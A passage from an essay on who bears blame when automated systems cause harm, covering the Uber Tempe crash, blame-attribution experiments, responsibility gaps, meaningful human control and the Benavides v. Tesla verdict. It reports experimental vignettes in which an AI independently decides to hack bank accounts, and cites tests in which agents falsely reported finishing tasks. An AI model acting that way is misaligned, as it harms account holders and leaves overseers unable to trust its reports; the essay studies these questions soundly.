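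Elish also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25 overdoses, which newspapers blamed on the computer. She suggests they did so partly because investigators had already spent months on the case, and partly because the machine gave its operators no sign of the malfunction. If she is right, operators are most at risk of unfair blame soon after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has examined the design.

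### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

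| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classed her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as an unknown object and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
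| 1.2 | Identified an emergency and suppressed braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the driver took over | Began to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system detected Herzberg in time but never identified her as crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

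Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent a collision after the delay, the system slowed the car only gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Uber relied on the driver to deal with such emergencies.

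The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, also re-created the scene on a closed course with a dummy and a standard Volvo. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

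### The case against the driver, and against Uber

Several facts count against the driver. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and had trained her to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks. Before setting off, she put her phone in the centre console, and her account streamed a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed that she had not. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the show and had looked down at a work phone.

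She also could have prevented the crash. Nothing blocked her view of Herzberg, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The pharmacist had no comparable chance because her screen did not show the patient's weight.

The evidence against Uber concerns decisions it made before the crash. About five months earlier, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. The few reviews it did between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, so it had reason to look more often. It had no safety division, and its safety manager was a head of operations with no experience in safety management.

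The NTSB called the Uber driver's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. Complacency explains why a driver's attention might drift, but it is a weaker excuse for setting up a phone before the trip. But she had already completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and she may have learned from those trips that she could safely look away. The substitution test does not clear her, because nobody knows what share of Uber's drivers did the same. The 18 violations do show that Uber's problem went beyond one careless employee.

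The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of drivers, and its lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture
- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
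- insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing by Arizona's transport department

The NTSB does not assign blame, so that ranking is not a verdict that the driver was most at fault. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that the crash was predictable and avoidable. He used the word "complacency" for the driver and also for Uber's managers, because the managers had dropped the second crew member when testing seemed to be going well.

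The criminal law treated the driver and Uber differently. In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The driver was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

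### How well Tempe fits the idea

The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, though it is often cited as a clear example. The driver had little control over the software, the disabled automatic braking or the size of the crew, but she had considerable control over her phone and could probably have prevented the crash. Much of the blame she received was therefore fair, and the stronger complaint is that Uber received too little.

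The claim that blaming the driver protects the company is also only partly true. According to Elish, the first headlines were about a self-driving car that had killed a pedestrian, and coverage turned to the driver after a video showed her looking down. Tempe's police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault, but that charges against the driver were possible. But Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test, Uber closed its Tempe operation, and the NTSB criticised the company at length. Uber's reputation suffered, although no court punished it. The difference in criminal outcomes doesn't prove that blaming the driver protected the company either, because prosecutors generally find it easier to prove one person negligent than to prove a crime by an organisation whose decisions were spread among many people.

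Carmakers benefited from a similar focus on drivers long before automation. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recall that the American car industry used to blame crashes on reckless drivers, until Ralph Nader challenged this view in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. They argue that accidents arise from whole systems, and that investigators should generally assume that operators acted in good faith on the information they had. This is a sensible default, but evidence can overturn it, as some of the evidence in Tempe does. Even if Uber's driver was reckless, the company needed better safeguards, because some drivers will always be reckless.

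### Experiments on shared mistakes

A single case can't show whether people generally blame operators too much. In an experiment, researchers can change only who or what made the mistake and keep the rest of the accident the same.

Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries might therefore react too mildly to faulty cars. In the Tempe crash, too, both the driver and the system failed.

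Later findings are mixed. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite two studies, both of which Awad worked on, that found people blamed automated vehicles more than humans. In the basic version of the story used in their own experiments, a user named Henry Brown asks an AI system to make money quickly, and the system decides on its own to hack into bank accounts. Participants in Britain and the United States rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100. The 50 who read this version gave the AI an average of 78 and Brown 45.

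In two further studies, they varied who chose the crime and who carried it out:

| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human orders the hacking and the AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| The human asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI sets its own goal and chooses hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders the hacking and the human does it | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money and the human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

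In Carro and Lagnado's study, participants mostly blamed whoever chose the crime. But when one party gave the order and the other carried it out, they blamed the human more in either role. They also blamed a human who chose to hack more than an AI that did the same (94 against 74). The researchers suggest that people see an AI following instructions as having little freedom to refuse, while a human given the same instructions could have said no. More autonomy did not always bring more blame, since participants blamed the AI about equally whether it chose only the method or the goal as well.

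### Adding the developer

In most of these stories, participants could blame only the user or the AI. A fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company had found in tests that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. This resembles the manager's decision to release the dosing program. In the other, the company had skipped the tests.

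When the user had ordered the crime, participants thought the user and the developer had caused it about equally, but blamed the user more. They thought the developer was best placed to foresee the harm. When the AI had chosen the crime, they rated the developer's causal role about as highly as the AI's.

Adding the developer had little effect on the ratings of the AI but lowered those of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money. In that version the user had also left the AI unsupervised, which one might expect to increase the user's blame. Participants judged the developer about as harshly for ignoring the test results as for not running the tests.

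A fifth study made a smaller change. It described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, the average blame given to the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Participants apparently took blame from one party to give it to another, even though they were free to give everyone a high score.

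### Working beside a machine

In the earlier bank story, it was clear who had decided what, but in a real workplace this may be unknown. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on such cases with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI, and participants were not told which member was at fault.

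Participants assigned more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was human. The difference ranged from 7 points on a 100-point scale (48 versus 41) to 14 points (66 versus 51). It also appeared when participants imagined themselves as the human team member, although one might expect them to protect themselves by blaming the machine. In one experiment, they gave themselves 56 points with an AI teammate and 45 with a human one.

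Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that an AI has less autonomy than a human, so the human is the one who could have questioned or overridden a decision. Their measurements of perceived autonomy support this, as do experiments in which Carro and Lagnado changed the AI's autonomy. The researchers did not preregister their methods and predictions, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

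This suggests that people might hold the pharmacist more responsible for an overdose if a program recommended it than if a colleague did. Yet she would probably have had less chance to question the program, since a colleague could have told her the patient's weight.

### What overseers feel

People who have performed an oversight task may judge their own responsibility differently from people who have only imagined one. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. In each situation, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always listed six actions, but a simulated AI made six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group.

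Participants with one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, and felt they had contributed less to it. Much like the pharmacist, they could accept or reject the recommendation but couldn't choose something better. Across all groups, participants rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. But in the final situation, every available action led to a crash for every group. People with several options therefore had no more power to prevent that crash than people with one, although they may not have known this. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might be tempted to offer such "pseudo-choices" to make overseers feel responsible. These choices would make an operator easier to blame without giving her more control.

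The study is less clear about whether overseers shift responsibility to the machine. According to its abstract, judgments about the AI did not differ between groups, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. Judgments about the developer did not differ.

In a car, the driver and the automation may both turn the wheel at the same time. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with two partly automated steering systems. One applied force to the wheel alongside the driver, and the other gave up control whenever the driver pushed against it. During each automated drive, the system steered towards a motorcycle without warning, and the driver had to prevent a collision. Afterwards the drivers rated statements about whether they had enough control,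 whether the car understood them, and whether they felt responsible.

The more a driver and the system pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers also said they felt less meaningful control when the system resisted their steering or conflicted with their intentions, and more when it gave gentle guidance that matched those intentions. So a driver who is legally responsible for a car may feel more or less in charge of it depending on how the wheel responds.

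George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary because the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. The drivers also knew that the automation might fail, and it failed on every automated drive, so they had more reason to stay alert than a driver on a familiar route. The experiment therefore can't show how much responsibility drivers feel after months of uneventful trips.

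### Why the results differ

Some of the findings seem to conflict because the studies asked different questions. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human working with an AI to a human working with another human, and gave no clue about who had made the mistake. Carro and Lagnado compared the human with the AI and told participants exactly what each had done. People can blame an AI for a crime it chose by itself, and suspect the human when nobody knows what happened, without contradicting themselves.

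Participants seem to have based blame more on who was free to do otherwise than on who acted last. The AI carried out the hacking in each of the first three stories in the table, but participants blamed it less than the human when it was following orders. The Tempe driver had the last chance to act and was free to watch the road. The pharmacist also acted last, and her hold button makes her look free to do otherwise. A news report that mentioned the button but not the one-minute limit would make her approval seem more blameworthy than it was.

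The bank experiments also suggest that people blame a user less when they can blame a developer too. The driver was the only defendant in the criminal case over the Tempe crash, which may have affected how the public divided the blame. A civil jury can be asked to consider the company as well, as a Florida jury was in 2025 when it found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash.

These explanations are still tentative because the studies used different tasks, and no single study varied all four of the amount of information, the order of events, the machine's autonomy and the number of possible culprits.

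### From blaming to deserving blame

Experiments like these can show how people are likely to react to a short account of an accident, which matters because journalists, managers and jurors often start with one. Carro and Lagnado also note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common-sense judgments. But their participants accepted the facts of the story as given, and their ratings had no consequences for anyone. Jurors hear disputed evidence from both sides and must decide together, so the experiments are a poor guide to what a particular jury would do.

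These findings are an even poorer guide to who deserves blame. Most people in a survey could blame the pharmacist only because nobody had told them about the tester's warning. Some of the results also reflect things that should not affect how much blame someone deserves. Describing an AI as two parts does not make its user less blameworthy, and a choice between two actions that both end in a crash does not give an overseer more control over the crash. Likewise, Douer and Meyer's students judged their own contribution partly by how good they thought the aid was.

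The experiments test only the second of the three claims in Elish's idea, that people blame operators. To show that the blame is unfair, researchers would also need to know how much control and knowledge the operator had. They could give participants two versions of the pharmacist's case, one in which she has ten minutes and can see the patient's weight, and one in which she has one minute and can't see it. If people blamed her equally in both, that would be good evidence they were ignoring her lack of control. If they blamed her much less in the second version, the unfairness would lie mainly in accounts that leave those details out.

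## Whether automation can leave nobody responsible

A moral crumple zone puts blame on an operator who had little control. The opposite failure is a harm for which nobody deserves blame, although someone might have deserved blame if people had done the work. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines make some of these harms unavoidable.

With an ordinary machine, the manual tells operators what to expect and so gives them control. They answer for the results if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias thought that learning machines break this arrangement:

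1. It is just to hold people responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so its maker cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. Operators often cannot supervise such a machine, because it has information they lack or works too fast.
4. When it causes harm, there may therefore be nobody whom it is just to hold responsible.

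One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The maker may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but can't say which passengers will wait too long in the meantime. Matthias did not expect people to give up such machines, because he believed fixed programs could not handle tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis.

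The pharmacist's overdose is not a case of this kind, because a tester had found the fault. But suppose a later version of the program adjusts its doses to how patients respond, and after some months begins to recommend too much of a drug for people with a rare kidney disorder. The company had tested the program carefully, the hospital had followed the instructions, the dose looked ordinary to the pharmacist, and none of them had foreseen the error.

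They could still have foreseen that a program that changes its own doses would sometimes get one wrong. Whether that is enough for blame depends on how specific a person's foresight has to be, which is unsettled. The argument is also strongest for machines that learn in use. If a program stops learning before its release, the company can at least test the version that hospitals will get.

### Four kinds of gap

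Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A partly automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain a decision to the people it affects | A doctor cannot tell a patient why a program reached its diagnosis |
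| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | Contractors for some American states could not or would not explain mistakes in the benefits systems they ran |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | A manager at a technology company sincerely believes that limiting its products' harmful effects is not her job |

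Finding someone to blame does not close the other gaps. In the pharmacy, the manager who ignored the tester's warning deserves blame, so there is no culpability gap. But the pharmacist can't tell the patient why the program's output was 660 milligrams. If the hospital is public and the company keeps its code secret, the hospital can't tell the public either. And the manager may have thought that patient safety was the hospital's concern.

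Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that culpability gaps existed before learning machines, since large organisations already had the problem of many hands. They worry that people who expect to escape blame will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to be compensated. Victims with no proper target for their anger may also look for a scapegoat, so a responsibility gap can help create a moral crumple zone.

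### Blaming the people who released it

An obvious reply to Matthias is that someone chose to release a machine they knew to be unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a military commander can be to blame for deploying an unpredictable weapon if it kills civilians, and a car company's manager for putting an unpredictable vehicle on public roads. They are less sure about engineers, who usually have less say over whether a machine is released.

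Matthias had partly anticipated this. He accepted that an elevator company might be at fault for selling its product without a proper warning, but he distinguished this from responsibility for what a particular elevator did. Releasing an unpredictable machine can also be reasonable. He describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. A false diagnosis harms a healthy person, but without the program there may have been no diagnosis at all. Requiring an expert to check each result would defeat the purpose, because the program is meant for places that have no expert.

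This reply therefore closes only part of the gap, because it does not cover harm from a risk that was worth taking. It covers people who took unreasonable risks, such as a company that let its program change doses without setting an upper limit.

### Accepting or sharing responsibility

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Such an agreement can create a duty to explain, apologise or pay, but it doesn't put the person at fault, because it doesn't give them the control that blame requires. A parent can likewise promise to pay for any window a child breaks without having broken one. The person may also be unable to refuse. If the hospital made the pharmacist sign for every dose, she would have to answer for more without gaining any power to prevent an overdose.

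Several people can also be responsible at once. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that holding one more person responsible doesn't leave less responsibility for the others. The hospital and the company could each have to answer fully for the same overdose. This is a good response to anyone who tries to avoid responsibility by blaming someone else. But sharing responsibility doesn't make people blameworthy if they weren't already. If a hundred people each made a reasonable decision, and together the decisions caused harm, it is still unclear what any of them did wrong.

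### Accepting some gaps

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that responsibility gaps are not new. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for autonomous machines if using them reduces the total risk, minimizes the risk to each person, and makes failures as rare as is technically feasible.

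Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable. They object that people know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge but not yet for AI. They also worry that a standard of technical feasibility would let engineers decide when engineers are to blame. Courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence, partly because professional opinion can favour the profession. These are good reasons to involve people other than engineers in setting the standard, but they don't show that nobody can set one. Engineers had to develop standards for bridges too. Simpson and Müller's reply should therefore become more convincing as standards for AI improve.

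John Danaher went further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face choices in which every option wrongs someone, such as which of two patients should receive the only available organ. Whoever decides may feel guilty for years. If a machine decided and nobody were responsible for its choice, nobody would have to bear that guilt.

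However, someone still has to decide how the machine weighs a patient's age against the urgency of the case. The patient who misses out also has a claim to an explanation. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a similar choice and argues that naming one factor in the chosen patient's favour would not be enough, because other factors favoured the other patient. The doctor would need to know what trade-offs the designers had built in. Danaher's argument may justify sparing people guilt, but it is a weaker reason to excuse them from explaining. It also doesn't apply to the pharmacist's overdose, which was a mistake, not a tragic choice.

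### Meaningful human control

Designers can also try to prevent gaps. In debates about autonomous weapons, campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" because a person can be present, and even able to intervene, without really steering what happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the phrase into two conditions:

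- **Tracking:** The system responds to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, as the relevant people see them, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

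Both conditions adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people control their own actions. The "system" here includes the people and organisations around the machine.

Tracking depends on what the system would do if the situation were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking snow and not the animal.

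The pharmacist's program had a similar flaw. The relevant reason is that no patient should receive more than 5 milligrams per kilogram, but the program responded to a weight of 132 in the same way whether it was in pounds or kilograms. The pharmacist was in no position to compensate for this, so the whole arrangement failed the tracking condition.

Tracing is harder to judge. The pharmacist knows people will hold her responsible, but she overestimates the program. The manager knows the program does not check units, but may assume that pharmacists will catch any errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a very similar case, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They conclude that this arguably creates a responsibility gap, because no single person meets both parts of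 the condition.

In the pharmacy case, that conclusion would be too lenient on the manager. The definition requires only that a person be in a position to understand, and someone who has read a safety warning can easily work out that an injured patient might blame them for ignoring it. People should not escape blame just because they do not feel responsible. Tracing is more useful as a requirement for the company and the hospital to meet before anything goes wrong. The company should have told the hospital about the missing check, and each should have named someone who knew the program's limits and had the authority to act on them.

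Looking for the reasons that shaped a system can also reveal more parties who share responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the tracking condition to the Tempe crash and assign some of the blame to both Uber and Arizona, because the car's behavior depended partly on Uber's wish to test its system on public roads and Arizona's wish to attract technology companies. But meaningful human control does not guarantee a good result. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both of its conditions.

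### When operators cannot follow a program's reasons

Kozlovski discusses an imaginary manager, Herbert, who rejects a job applicant named April because an accredited program advised him to. The program is biased against Black women, but it gives no reasons for its recommendations, and Herbert has good grounds for trusting it. Kozlovski thinks that Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination and cannot explain it, and that his decision does not show prejudice on his part.

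Whether anyone can have meaningful control over such a program depends on what counts as understanding what a system can do. Kozlovski notes that the framework deliberately leaves this vague so that it can apply to many kinds of system. A strict reading would require someone to know why the program rejected April, which rules out meaningful control over any program whose reasons are hidden. A looser reading requires only knowing how the program usually behaves and where it fails, which is possible for some of these programs. The looser reading is more plausible, at least for blame. Doctors answer for prescribing drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because they can know the effects and risks.

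People can also test tracking without seeing inside the program. Herbert's employer could resubmit April's application with only her race changed, just as a researcher could show the animal classifier a husky in the snow. Such tests can reveal a bias, but only if someone thinks to look for it. If the employer never ran the test, it may deserve blame for that, but April still would not know why the program rejected her. An opaque program can therefore leave a moral accountability gap even when someone is to blame.

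Kozlovski doubts that adding explanations would always close that gap. If hundreds of variables each made a small difference, an explanation that names three of them could be misleading. A program can also produce a convincing explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. Sometimes the reasons do not favour either option, as may happen when two patients need the same organ. A program could flag these cases and leave them to a person, but the program would be much less useful if such cases were common. The pharmacist has a simpler problem, because the dose follows from a formula that the screen could show.

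### Setting the rules before an agent acts

AI agents plan and carry out many steps by themselves, so there may be no single decision to explain. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose agent answers her email and schedules her meetings. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a slot that is already full, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need her supervision. Checking every message would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and she would not see the pattern in any one refusal. If she looked only at the overall results, she might notice the pattern too late.

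Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge should do much of the oversight before the agent starts. She writes down its purposes, its limits, the values it should weigh and when it must ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises these instructions, for example by giving students priority. This is a practical way to meet the tracking condition, because the instructions specify which of her reasons the agent should follow.

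They combine this with an idea that Maximilian Kiener, one of the team, calls strict moral answerability. If the agent causes a kind of harm that her role requires her to guard against, she owes the people affected an account of it, even if she did nothing wrong. She owes it because she could have taken precautions earlier. She may be able to justify what happened or offer a good excuse. If her instructions were careless and she has no excuse, she may deserve blame. If they were sound but the software failed to follow them, its provider has to answer.

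This improves on the proposal to accept responsibility in advance, because the duty comes from a role and a real opportunity to prevent harm rather than from a signature. It also means that someone may have to answer for a harm even when nobody was at fault. But it gives no grounds for blaming anyone for the harms that worried Matthias, and Baum and colleagues do not say that it should. They hold that a neglected student is still entitled to an account when nobody can reconstruct which factors affected the agent's decision, so the student may learn little from whoever has to answer.

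In the pharmacy case, the hospital and the company had most of the earlier opportunities. The hospital could have required the program to refer any recorded weight above 120 kilograms to a pharmacist with time to check it, which would have stopped the overdose. The pharmacist did not set the program's rules, so under this approach she is much less responsible than her name on the approval suggests. However, Baum and colleagues developed the approach for one person in charge of one or more agents, and say that applying it to an institution such as a hospital needs further work.

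Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that people can write instructions and keep inspection records without controlling anything. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes a similar danger for people who supervise drone swarms in disasters. An organisation can turn its oversight duties into prompts on the operator's screen, leaving the operator formally responsible but without a practical way to interrupt or disagree. Inspection also depends on reliable records, and Baum and colleagues cite tests from 2026 in which agents falsely reported finishing tasks. They doubt that present agents can meet their requirements and conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents can.

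## How courts and statutes divide liability

Someone has to bear the loss from a harm even when no one deserves blame for it. If a court finds no one liable, the victim usually bears it. Courts and legislatures therefore need rules for dividing losses, and these rules depend only partly on blame.

### Negligence, defects and percentages

A person is negligent if they owe someone a duty of care, fail to take reasonable care, and cause harm as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand defined reasonable care as taking any precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a check on the units would have cost the pharmacist's software company $10,000, and that leaving it out created a 2% chance of an injury worth $2 million. The expected loss is $40,000, so the company was negligent. Courts seldom have such figures, but the tester's warning still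 matters because it gave the company a reason to raise its estimate of the probability.

Following common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but not proof, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Judge Learned Hand gave this reason in 1932 when he held the owners of two tugs liable for lacking working radios, which few tug owners then supplied.

Product liability can be stricter, because in many American states the maker of a defective product is liable even if it took reasonable care. A product can be defective because of its design or inadequate warnings. Florida has two tests for a defective design, which the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the second, it is defective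 if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The dosing program would probably be defective under both. But American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and a court that treated it as a service would make the patient prove negligence.

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility. Suppose the patient's loss is $1 million and the jury assigns 60% to the company, 30% to the hospital and 10% to the pharmacist. In some places each party owes only its own share, so the patient loses $600,000 if the company is bankrupt. In others, the patient can collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays must seek the others' shares from them. The hospital, as the pharmacist's employer, would normally pay her $100,000 share. Jurors have no formula for these percentages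 like the numerical measures of responsibility that researchers have proposed, and they can consider both fault and causal contribution.

### The crash at Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how courts divide liability when a driver and an automated system both fail. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) summarizes the pretrial evidence. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road near Key Largo. He had switched on Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed. Autopilot limited itself to 45 miles per hour off the highway, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62, which overrode the speed control but left the steering on.

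McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but gave no warning of them and did not brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

The evidence against McGee was strong. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, though he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet. He accepted that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on. In the three months he had owned the car, he received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locks out an inattentive driver. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot.

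Those strikeouts also counted against Tesla, which had recorded them without significantly restricting McGee's use of the system. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but it also worked on the road where he crashed. McGee knew that the car would not stop for signs, but testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car.

The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective because it did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads, make sure that drivers paid attention, or brake for hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Stempel (2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom let these claims go to trial but dismissed claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. She held that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because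 he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

### How 33% became $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It also put a value on each plaintiff's loss. The court's judgment, as quoted in a motion by Tesla (2025), ordered the company to pay a third of these sums, less a fraction:

| Plaintiff | Loss found by the jury | Tesla's 33% |
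|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's mother | $35 million | $11.55 million |
| Benavides Leon's father | $24 million | $7.92 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. These were against Tesla alone, so the percentages of fault did not reduce them. Tesla's total was $242.57 million, which most reports round to $243 million.

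Some reports give other figures. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives the verdict as $329 million, the full $129 million plus the punitive damages. That total includes McGee's share of about $86 million, which Tesla does not owe. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash* reports $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, which is the sum of her parents' two awards.

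Punitive damages make up 82% of the total, so the amount Tesla owed depended far more on the jury's opinion of its conduct than on the division of fault. Moving ten percentage points of fault from Tesla to McGee would have saved the company only $12.9 million.

If McGee had been the one suing, he would have received nothing in most states because he was 67% at fault. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes this rule and points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. Florida adopted such a rule in 2023. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury put no blame on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. A maker can therefore owe money for a design mainly when it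 injures a bystander rather than the driver.

### Tesla's arguments

In its motion, Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. It argued first that the car was not defective, because Florida law requires a design to be judged by the state of the art when the car was made. Of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6, which was designed for hands-free driving, restricted it to certain roads. Only four models used a camera to monitor the driver. Automatic braking systems were designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, because braking for objects beside the road could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. Tesla's car had detected the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", which collects data for future features and cannot brake or steer. Tesla also said that none of the best 2019 cars could have avoided the crash at that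 speed.

This is persuasive about braking, since the plaintiffs did not identify any car that would have stopped. It is weaker about where drivers could use Autopilot. Tesla stated in its own manual that the steering feature was unsuitable for such roads, and the car must have been able to detect when it was on one, because it applied the 45-mile-per-hour limit. Other makers' similar choices are relevant evidence, but as with the tugs, they don't prove that Tesla's choice was reasonable.

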